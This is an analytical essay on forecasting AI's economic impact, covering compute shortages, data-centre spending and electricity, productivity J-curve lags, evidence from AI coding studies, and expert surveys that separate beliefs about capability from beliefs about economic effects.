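Suppose customers want 150 units of AI work and a company can supply 100. During the next quarter, demand grows by 60% and capacity by 20%. Recorded usage will grow by 20%, which measures how quickly the company installed chips, not how quickly demand grew.

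*The Anthropic Trajectory* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in usage and got about 80-fold. Like the company's revenue figure, the 80-fold figure is probably an annualised rate for the first quarter of 2026.

Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold growth in a quarter, and 80-fold is about threefold. If Anthropic had started the quarter with no spare capacity and expanded at the planned tenfold annual rate while demand grew at the 80-fold rate, it could have served only about 60% of demand by the end of the quarter. Outsiders would have seen usage grow 1.8-fold, annualised it to tenfold, and concluded that the plan had been right.

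In fact, Anthropic served much more than that, by finding additional capacity or getting more out of what it had. It also lowered customers' quotas at busy hours, so even the 80-fold rate probably understates how fast demand grew. When a company that has been limiting usage opens a new data centre, its usage may jump just because existing customers can send requests they had been holding back.

The shortage extended beyond Anthropic. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them was growing about tenfold. Usage cannot grow as fast as demand for long. If supply and demand started out equal, customers would want at least 2.5 times as many tokens after a year as the chips could produce. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.8, prices would have to roughly triple to remove the excess. Developers can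 also ration access, as Anthropic did, or direct customers to smaller models.

When usage levels off, the cause is probably a compute shortage if prices and waiting times are rising, and more likely weak demand if prices are falling and chips sit idle. The pause in Zhu's price index in early 2026 is consistent with a shortage, though the data are too noisy to confirm one.

### Capital spending and sold-out chips

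Companies have responded to the shortage by investing heavily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about four times the level when GPT-4 came out. In April, Axios expected nearly $700 billion for the whole year, which would require about $180 billion in each remaining quarter if both counts cover the same companies. Axios said even that would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

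Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $700 billion would pay for 14 million H100-equivalents and 22 GW of data centres. The real total for 2026 could be lower, because some of the spending goes to power contracts, leases for later years and maintenance. It could also be higher, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom alone shipped custom chips for Google equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the second.

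Companies that rent out chips reported in late 2026 that they had almost nothing left to sell. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, collected their figures:

- CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said it was "largely sold out through 2027". Its prices for older chips, including the H100's generation, rose by 30% to 50% in a single quarter.
- Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

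These companies want investors to believe that demand is strong, so their general statements deserve some caution. The price rises are better evidence, because chips normally lose value as faster ones arrive, and customers would be unlikely to pay more for old chips if they could easily get new ones.

Sold-out capacity doesn't prove that people will use it, because AI developers sign contracts years ahead based on their own forecasts of demand. Treating these contracts as evidence of usage in 2028 would partly mean using one forecast to confirm another. CoreWeave's contracts for future business total about $132.5 billion, and some of that could disappear if a large customer ran out of money.

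Thoelcke also quotes the investor Stephanie Link, who in November lowered her expectation for data centre spending by 2030 from $7 trillion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion. Spending could fall short even while chips are sold out and customers are waiting, because builders may lack electricity, permits, skilled workers or affordable loans. Lower investment forecasts should therefore reduce the maximum usage in a forecast, but they aren't evidence that people want less AI.

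### Electricity forecasts

Electricity provides another check on usage. Analysts can estimate it from the supply side, by counting chips:

electricity = chips installed × power per chip, including cooling × hours × average load

They can also start from demand, multiplying the number of tokens by the energy each one takes. The example with short requests uses about 0.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and the one with long requests uses about 4.8 TWh.

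Counting chips suits short forecasts, because manufacturers have already sold or scheduled most of the chips that will run next year. Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip shipments with the rated power of each type. The main danger is confusing chips with H100-equivalents. Broadcom's third-quarter shipments were roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, they would need 1.2 GW. Applying New Carlisle's 1.6 kilowatts to each H100-equivalent would give over 3 GW, which is too high because newer chips do more computation with the same power. This method also counts chips that are waiting for a building or a grid connection.

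A forecast that starts from demand shows how adoption changes electricity use, but uncertainty about tokens per request carries over into the result. The forecast also leaves out training unless the analyst adds it separately.

Official forecasts rely heavily on counting equipment. In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used shipments of servers and AI chips to estimate that all US data centres consumed 176 TWh in 2023 and would consume 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The International Energy Agency also models the stock of servers. In 2025, it projected that data centres' consumption worldwide would grow from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 add assumptions about demand, including faster or slower adoption of AI, and range from about 700 to 1,700 TWh.

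A usage forecast cannot come true if the usage would need more electricity than the installed chips could draw. If it would need far less, the remaining chips are training models, serving uses that the forecast missed, or standing idle.

Electricity use grows more slowly than compute in all of these forecasts, partly because they include ordinary data centres and partly because chips are becoming more efficient. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold a year. At these rates, a forecast that assumed its electricity use would grow as fast as its compute would be a third too high after one year and about 2.4 times the actual figure after three.

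## Estimating the delay between use and economic output

A usage forecast can pass the checks on price and compute without showing how much more the economy will produce, or when. Firms may have to reorganise before AI helps them much. Time saved on one task may not raise output if production is limited by a step that AI doesn't speed up, and official statistics may miss some of the benefit. A forecaster should separate these explanations, because reorganisation can raise output later, a bottleneck limits output until somebody removes it, and some uncounted benefits will never appear in gross domestic product (GDP).

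### Spending that comes before the gains

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, studied general purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through most of the economy and lead to further inventions. Firms that adopt one have to train staff, rewrite procedures and adapt software. They pay for this work, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as output, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, the new skills, procedures and software help produce goods that statisticians do count, and measured productivity is too high, so a graph of the error over time dips and then rises like the letter J.

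Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the firm produces 10% more than it did at the start.

| Year | Employees redesigning work | Goods produced | Measured productivity (start = 100) | Productivity including the hidden asset |
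|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 million | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | $11 million | 110 | about 105 |

The redesign costs $1 million of goods a year, and the last column values it at that cost. By year 3, the firm has a hidden asset worth $2 million. If that asset must earn 25% a year to cover its depreciation and a normal return, it accounts for $500,000 of the extra output, and only the other $500,000 is a true productivity gain. A forecaster who looked only at year 1 would think that AI had made the firm 10% less productive, while one who looked only at the change from year 2 to year 3 would see a 22% improvement and forecast gains that are far too large.

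For a whole economy, the error in a year's productivity growth is

understatement = hidden investment per dollar of measured investment × measured investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose each dollar of measured investment comes with $1.70 of hidden investment, and measured investment is 1% of output. If investment is growing by 40% a year and the accumulated stock by 10%, statistics understate productivity growth by 0.51 percentage points. If measured investment later reaches 2% of output but investment grows by only 5% a year while the stock grows by 15%, statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.34 points. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow equally fast, even if firms are still making hidden investments.

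In a later revision of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher if hidden assets were counted. Most of the difference came from software, while AI's contribution was small but growing. They inferred the size of the hidden assets from how far companies' stock market value exceeded their recorded assets. This method is reasonable over several decades but would be risky for AI companies today, because a stock market bubble would look the same as hidden investment.

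### Electric motors and computers

In a steam-powered factory, belts carried power from a central engine, so owners had to arrange their machines around the belts. Electric motors on individual machines let owners arrange them in the order of the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economic historian Paul David's 1990 finding that reinventing factory layouts took a generation. Wyonch notes in *From Hype to Output* (2026) that electricity dates from the 1880s but didn't transform manufacturing until the 1920s. If a factory had only swapped its steam engine for a motor, as in Narayanan's example, a survey would have counted it as an adopter decades before most of the gains.

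Computers took less time to raise productivity. In July 2026, the Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated their effect from data on many industries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that she found a modest drag on productivity for about four years, statistically significant gains only after eight, and a peak effect of roughly 0.6 percentage points in year 12. The main obstacle was the need to reorganise work. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and new ways of working, and spending on reorganisation didn't take off until the mid-1990s. The industries that invested most in redesigning their work gained the most, rather than those that adopted computers earliest. Gains were also delayed because chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s and the internet became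 valuable only when many people used it.

Applying these lags to AI requires a starting date. Lichtenberg uses ChatGPT's launch in 2022 as the equivalent of the personal computer's launch in 1981, but other dates are defensible:

| Start | Reason for choosing it | Significant gains after | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Companies were already investing $26 billion to $39 billion a year in AI | 2024 | 2028 |
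| 2022 | ChatGPT's launch | 2030 | 2034 |
| 2025 | Programmers began using AI agents widely | 2033 | 2037 |

Starting the twelve-year lag in 2022 assumes that firms began the relevant investments when a chatbot became popular, and that better models since then have not restarted the process. The history of computers gives some reason to doubt this. A twelve-year lag from 1981 would have put the national productivity boom in 1993, but it came only in the late 1990s. One explanation is that the lag runs from an industry's investment rather than from a product's launch. If so, the peak would come after 2034, because most investment in generative AI is more recent than 2022.

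The comparison also assumes that firms will reorganise as quickly as they did for computers. Peng found that investment in AI hardware is rising faster than computer investment did at the same stage, while investment in reorganisation appears to be moving more slowly. Official statistics may miss some of the reorganisation. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of spending on AI-related intangible assets in 2026. That is roughly 40 cents for each dollar of the nearly $700 billion in capital spending that Axios expected from the largest cloud companies, far below $1.70, though the comparison is rough because those companies serve customers worldwide and use many of their chips for training.

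### From code to finished software

The best evidence on how AI use becomes output comes from programming, where developers leave a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

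| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Comparing developers a year apart could also capture other changes between the two years, although the team's tests of the method on non-AI coding tools support the results.

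The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. If the two stages have equal weight, this elasticity gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

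with everything equal to 1 at the start. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If the firm doubles the code and also finds a way to get 20% more done in the human stage, output rises by 42%. Waiting longer doesn't remove this kind of bottleneck. Somebody has to speed up the human stage or automate it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm gave its staff AI tools without spending limits. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

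Some of that rise had causes other than AI. For their main estimate, He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, removed changes that affected the whole company, and got a multiple of 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

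The effect took time to develop. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI. In a month-by-month analysis, their output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. Some of this increase may be due to learning, but the models also improved during those months, and the study could not separate the two.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded by expanding automatic review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of pull requests, but the data don't show how useful the additional code was. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than an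 industry average.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found that more new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but attributes only a 3.6% rise in developers' quarterly code contributions to AI. A forecaster who treated AI's share of new code as a productivity gain would therefore greatly overestimate that gain.

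Evidence from whole businesses is weaker. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, more large firms were scaling AI agents than a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37%. That share doesn't show the size of the gains at those firms, which may have grown. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on productivity, but they would probably struggle to notice a 1% gain, so their answers are better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

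### Output that statistics miss

Firms mostly rent AI by the month or by the token instead of buying it. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains how this distorts industry statistics. Suppose a firm sells $10 million of goods and buys $4 million of supplies, so its value added is $6 million. If it starts paying $500,000 a year for AI and sells no more than before, its value added falls to $5.5 million, and its measured productivity falls by about 8%. If it had bought a server and software for the same amount, statisticians would have recorded an investment and left its value added at $6 million.

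The AI provider's value added rises when the customer's falls, so the two effects roughly cancel out in national totals, but not in comparisons between industries. Industries that rent a lot of AI can look less productive than they are, while the industry that supplies it looks more profitable.

GDP statistics also leave out much of what people get from free products. Wyonch cites an estimate that better smartphones added about 0.63 percentage points a year to Americans' welfare without being counted in GDP. Free chatbots probably have similar uncounted benefits, since most messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans are unrelated to work. These benefits won't appear in GDP later, so they should be left out of a GDP forecast and added separately to a forecast of welfare.

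Forecasters can also err in the opposite direction by treating spending on AI as output from its use. Wyonch reports estimates that AI added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025, mainly through investment in data centres and equipment. That spending would have counted towards GDP even if nobody had used the data centres, though imported chips reduce its contribution. Forecasters should therefore subtract investment in AI before asking whether the use of AI has raised output.

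### Modelling the delay separately from adoption

An adoption curve gives the share of the economy that starts using AI each year. A second curve, the gain profile, gives the effect on adopters one year later, two years later and so on. Combining them gives

effect in year t = sum over all earlier years s and year t itself of (share of output adopting in year s × gain after t − s years)

Suppose firms producing 10% of the economy's output adopt AI each year for five years, and then adoption stops. In the delayed case, a firm's productivity is 2% below normal for its first two years with AI, normal in the third, and 10% above normal from the fourth. In the small case, it is 1% above normal from the start.

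| Year | Share of output at adopting firms | Effect on the economy, delayed gain | Effect on the economy, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | −0.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 30% | −0.4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

In year 4, the two cases look almost identical in national data, although the final gain in one is ten times that in the other. The delayed effect grows fastest when adoption has nearly stopped, so someone who assumed that output follows adoption immediately would look to a newer model to explain that growth.

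The gain profile has to match the measure of adoption. The Census measure counts even slight use, so its profile should start with a long period of little effect. If adoption instead means running agents across a firm's operations, much of the reorganisation has already happened and the delay should be shorter. When a firm later extends AI to new tasks, those tasks need their own starting date.

Peng's lags for computers are for whole industries, so they probably include the time firms in each industry took to adopt computers. Adding eight years to the end of an adoption curve would then count part of the delay twice. A forecaster can apply the industry lags directly to investment and leave out the adoption curve, or use an adoption curve with lags measured within firms. The second option models the process in more detail, but long-running evidence from individual firms is scarce, and the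 nine months in He and colleagues' analysis come from programmers at a single company.

### Telling a delayed gain from a small one

National productivity is a poor test for the first several years, as the example shows. More detailed data can distinguish the two cases sooner:

| What to observe | If the gain is delayed | If the gain is small |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity by time since adoption | Early adopters pull ahead of recent ones | Early and recent adopters gain about the same |
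| Spending on training and redesign | Rises before productivity does | Stays low, or rises without later gains |
| Finished work compared with drafts | Catches up as firms remove bottlenecks | Continues to lag |
| Use of AI outside the software industry | Keeps growing and spreads to core work | Levels off even as AI gets cheaper |

Comparing firms by time since adoption is the most direct approach, but early adopters often differ from other firms to begin with. In He and colleagues' study, developers who adopted early were already much more productive than their coworkers. Researchers therefore have to compare each firm with its own past, and also compare firms that use the same models but adopted them at different times. Otherwise, they could mistake gains from a better model for delayed gains from an old one.

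For the economy as a whole, Bontadini and colleagues propose watching the share of income that goes to AI capital (the software, data and computing equipment behind AI) and the rental price of that capital, meaning the cost of using it for a year. They treat announced investment in data centres only as a leading indicator, because it shows what companies expect and not what customers gain. An owner of AI capital has to charge

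rental price = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + rate at which the purchase price is falling)

If equipment costs $100, the required return is 5%, depreciation is 30% and prices fall by 20% a year, a year's use costs $55. When the same equipment costs $80 a year later, its rental price is $44. (The draft's main formula subtracts the last term, but the derivation in its footnote implies adding it.)

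Bontadini and colleagues use token prices as a substitute for the rental price. From 19 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026, they estimate that the price of AI adjusted for capability fell by 38.5% a year, with a 95% interval from 14% to 56%. This is close to Zhu's 40%. However, they adjust for capability by dividing a model's price by its ECI score. A score of 150 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 75, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact rate.

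A falling rental price makes more uses of AI worthwhile, but it doesn't show that firms have found them. AI's income share is meant to show this, but it can also mislead. Suppose the rental price halves while wages stay the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between AI and labour, firms use 41% more AI per worker but spend 29% less on it. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. Bontadini and colleagues estimated elasticities below 1 for earlier digital technology, using data from 12 countries between 1998 and 2019. If AI is similar, its income share could fall while its use spreads, so a forecaster also needs to know how much AI firms use.

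In US data up to 2024, most of the rise in the income share of digital capital came from the software industry itself. In other industries the share rose modestly, though somewhat more when Bontadini and colleagues included payments for cloud services. This pattern is consistent with either an early stage of diffusion or a technology that mainly benefits software companies.

Because the J-curve predicts disappointing figures at first, people can use it to explain them away indefinitely. A forecaster who relies on it should state in advance when and in which industries the gains should appear. For example, if the delay began in 2022 and lasts as long as it did for computers, the industries that reorganised earliest should show clear gains soon after 2030. If those industries have invested heavily in redesigning their work and still show no gains by 2034, the forecaster should lower the estimate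 of the gain rather than extend the estimate of the delay.

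## Asking experts about capability and diffusion separately

Clear productivity data may be years away, so forecasters who need an estimate now often ask experts. An expert's forecast of economic growth is easy to score later, but it combines beliefs about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much output that use will add. Two experts can therefore disagree about all three and still give the same number.

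### One growth forecast, two sets of beliefs

Suppose that two economists, Anna and Ben, both expect growth of 2.4% a year. The forecaster then asks each of them how likely rapid AI progress is, and how fast the economy would grow with and without it:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth with it | Growth without it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 3% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Ben | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |

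The answers fit together through

overall forecast = chance of rapid progress × growth with it + (1 − chance) × growth without it

Anna expects capable AI but thinks it would change the economy only a little. Ben thinks it would change the economy a great deal but doubts that it will arrive. If both saw new models and concluded that rapid progress was 90% likely, Anna would raise her forecast to 2.9% and Ben his to 5.6%.

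Forecasts of dates have the same problem. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett said that even if AI matched people at everything and ran cheaply, he would be only 70% to 80% sure of economic growth above 30% a year. At 75%, and if such growth requires that AI, the growth can't have a 50% chance of happening by a given date unless the AI has at least a two-thirds chance of existing by then (0.5 ÷ 0.75). His median date for the growth is therefore later than his median date for the capability, even with no adoption lag.

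Conditional questions of this kind separate capability from what follows it, but they still combine adoption and economic response. Anna might forecast 3% because she thinks few firms would use the AI, or because she thinks most would use it and gain little. To find out which, the forecaster has to ask her how widely firms would use the AI under the same scenario.

### A survey with three scenarios

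*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked five groups conditional questions between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public. Most of the analysis combines the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average, and respondents explained their answers in writing.

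Respondents estimated the chance that each of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

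A capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The instructions also said that the scenarios described capability, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth, first with everything taken into account and then assuming rapid progress.

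| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract gives "around 4%" for growth under rapid progress. That figure is for experts in general, and the median economist expects less.

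A forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the 2021–25 average of 2.4%, but it is higher than most government and private forecasts for the period it covers. Those are around 2%, because forecasters expect growth to slow.

The economists' answers for 2025–29 are also consistent with one another. Their medians were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

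0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28% and the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the result would rise only to 2.6%.

### Why economists expect so little extra growth

In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset part of the gain. Some thought that shortages of energy, chips and data centres would limit firms' use of AI, however capable it became.

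Some economists also worried that rapid progress could reduce output through social unrest, war or many people leaving work. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, compared with about 62% now. The researchers attribute roughly half of that fall to AI.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey it ran with academic co-authors, also looked at the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts. Many of them expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh the obstacles. That disagreement is partly about economics, because Acemoglu's formula and similar task-based estimates leave out faster research.

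### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues then measured how much each kind of belief contributes to the spread of forecasts. For growth and several other outcomes, respondents gave a 10th and a 90th percentile as well as a median, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers. From these they worked out what the person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They dropped people whose answers could not be reconciled. (The paper's text puts these at 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, while its appendix gives 6% to 16%.)

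Pooling the remaining distributions gives a total variance with four sources. The table shows them for the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 and for Anna's and Ben's forecasts, assuming that Anna's and Ben's both have a standard deviation of one percentage point within each scenario.

| Source of variance | Anna and Ben | 69 economists, less those dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 54% | 78.7% |
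| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 20% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 23% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 3% | 0.3% |

About 84% of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Of the disagreement among economists, about 98% concerns growth within a scenario and only 2% concerns how capable AI will be. The AI experts' answers show the same pattern. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 14.3% of their total variance, and disagreement about capability accounts for 0.5%.

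The last row is small partly because of how the calculation works:

disagreement about the scenario = (difference in expected growth between scenarios)² × variance of people's probabilities

In the pooled forecast for Anna and Ben, growth is 3.6% with rapid progress and 2% without it, a gap of 1.6 points. The 3.6% gives Anna's forecast of 3% four times the weight of Ben's 6%, because she thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as he does. Her probability of rapid progress is 15 points above their average and his is 15 points below, so this disagreement accounts for 1.6² × 0.15², or 0.058, of the total variance of 1.84.

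The published figures imply that the surveyed economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so even large disagreements about its likelihood contribute little to the total variance. If they expected it to add ten points, the same disagreements would contribute a hundred times as much variance. The result therefore might not hold for a group that expected explosive growth.

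Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also puts some disagreement in the wrong row. Two economists could agree about growth in every scenario and about the chance of rapid progress, but disagree about whether slow or moderate progress is more likely. The calculation would count this as disagreement about economic effects. This error is probably small, perhaps about two of the 16.1 percentage points, judging by the spread of the economists' probabilities.

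### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Tom Cunningham (October 2025) wrote up recurring conversations at a conference called The Curve and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". As Karger and colleagues quote him, he thought that people disagreed mainly about how quickly capability would improve, and less about AI's current impact, the speed of adoption, or how easily AI's work could replace people's.

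Published forecasts give his view some support. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 of them. In 12, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two are GATE, at 30 points, and a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, at 18. In both, AI can take over all work. Many of the low estimates, including those for the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank, use Acemoglu's method, which holds the range of exposed tasks fixed. Some forecasts measure productivity and others world output, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

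Cunningham compared published models and conversations at an AI conference, and judged from people's arguments what divided them. Karger and colleagues surveyed individuals from five groups and used a variance decomposition to separate the causes of disagreement. Their decomposition covers the spread within each group, whereas Cunningham was explaining the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts. Very high forecasts also have limited influence on the decomposition, because the researchers capped growth at 10% to stop outliers from dominating.

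The survey and Cunningham's reading can therefore both be right about the forecasts they examined, but they conflict over what economists would forecast if they accepted that AI will be highly capable. If capability were the only real disagreement, economists told to assume rapid progress should have come close to the high forecasts. They forecast growth of 3.3% to 3.5%, while growth in GATE can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The survey is better evidence here than Cunningham's reading because economists answered the question directly.

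The survey can't show how much of this remaining gap comes from adoption. In GATE, firms use AI as soon as the benefits exceed the costs, whereas many of the economists expected long delays. These economists might accept GATE's economics and reject only its assumption about when firms start using AI.

### What experts expect about adoption

Karger and colleagues also asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist. The economists' medians were:

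| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Everything taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% |

An estimated 3.35% of work hours involved generative AI in 2024. Economists expect three times as much use by 2030 with rapid progress as with slow progress, so they think use depends heavily on capability. But even if AI surpassed people at most tasks in 2030, they expect only about a quarter of work hours to involve generative AI. Superforecasters are more cautious about the long run, with a median forecast of only 33% of work hours in 2050 under rapid progress.

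These answers give a rough check on the step from AI use to output. The median economist expects labour productivity to grow by 3.2% a year up to 2030 if AI progress is rapid and by 2.0% if it is slow. Over five years, that difference would make output per hour about 6% higher. If all of it came from the additional 16.2% of hours that AI assists, each of those hours would have to produce about 37% more. That is above the 15% gain in the customer support field study, though not impossible for much better AI. Some of the extra output would probably come from robots and faster research instead, which would lower the required gain.

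The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month so that researchers can see how their views change. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its first three rounds. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and there are separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public. The experts' medians for the United States in 2030 were:

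| Measure | Earlier figure | Median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship or emotional support every day | 6% | 15% |
| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | not given | 20% |
| Electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% |

For work hours, the median expert also gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The public's median forecast was only 10%.

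The LEAP experts' 18% is nearly twice the 10.1% that economists gave Karger and colleagues for much the same quantity. The mix of professions may not explain the gap, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between types of expert. The LEAP experts answered a few months earlier and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about eight hours for Karger and colleagues' survey, but nobody has shown that either difference mattered. A forecaster who takes a starting assumption from these surveys should try both values.

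In February 2026, LEAP included a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey. The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys, and forecast growth under rapid progress was 3.0% instead of 3.3%. The two samples contain different economists, so this isn't a clean test, but it fits the finding that a higher chance of capable AI does little to raise economists' growth forecasts.

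### Limits of asking experts

Nobody has lived in an economy where AI outperforms people at most tasks, so respondents have little to base a conditional forecast on. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data that the survey displayed prominently. The rapid scenario also combines intellectual work with robotics, and respondents who departed from it mostly imagined faster progress in intellectual work and slower progress in robotics. If some economists imagined weaker AI than others, the decomposition would count part of their disagreement about capability as disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect was limited, because the written explanations were broadly consistent.

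The baseline that respondents see can also affect their forecasts. LEAP showed its experts a figure of 2% for AI-assisted work hours, from an early version of the research by Bick and colleagues. A later version implied 4.1%. Experts who forecast by multiplying the current level might have given a much higher answer if they had seen the newer figure.

The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, or 3%, completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting for experience and continent changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in opinion. People willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may think differently about it from their colleagues.

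A forecaster who copies only the medians also misses how unsure the respondents are. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for growth in 2045–49 was 3.5%, but the median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0% and 7.0%. Over 20 years, an economy growing at 1.0% a year becomes 22% larger, while one growing at 7.0% nearly quadruples.

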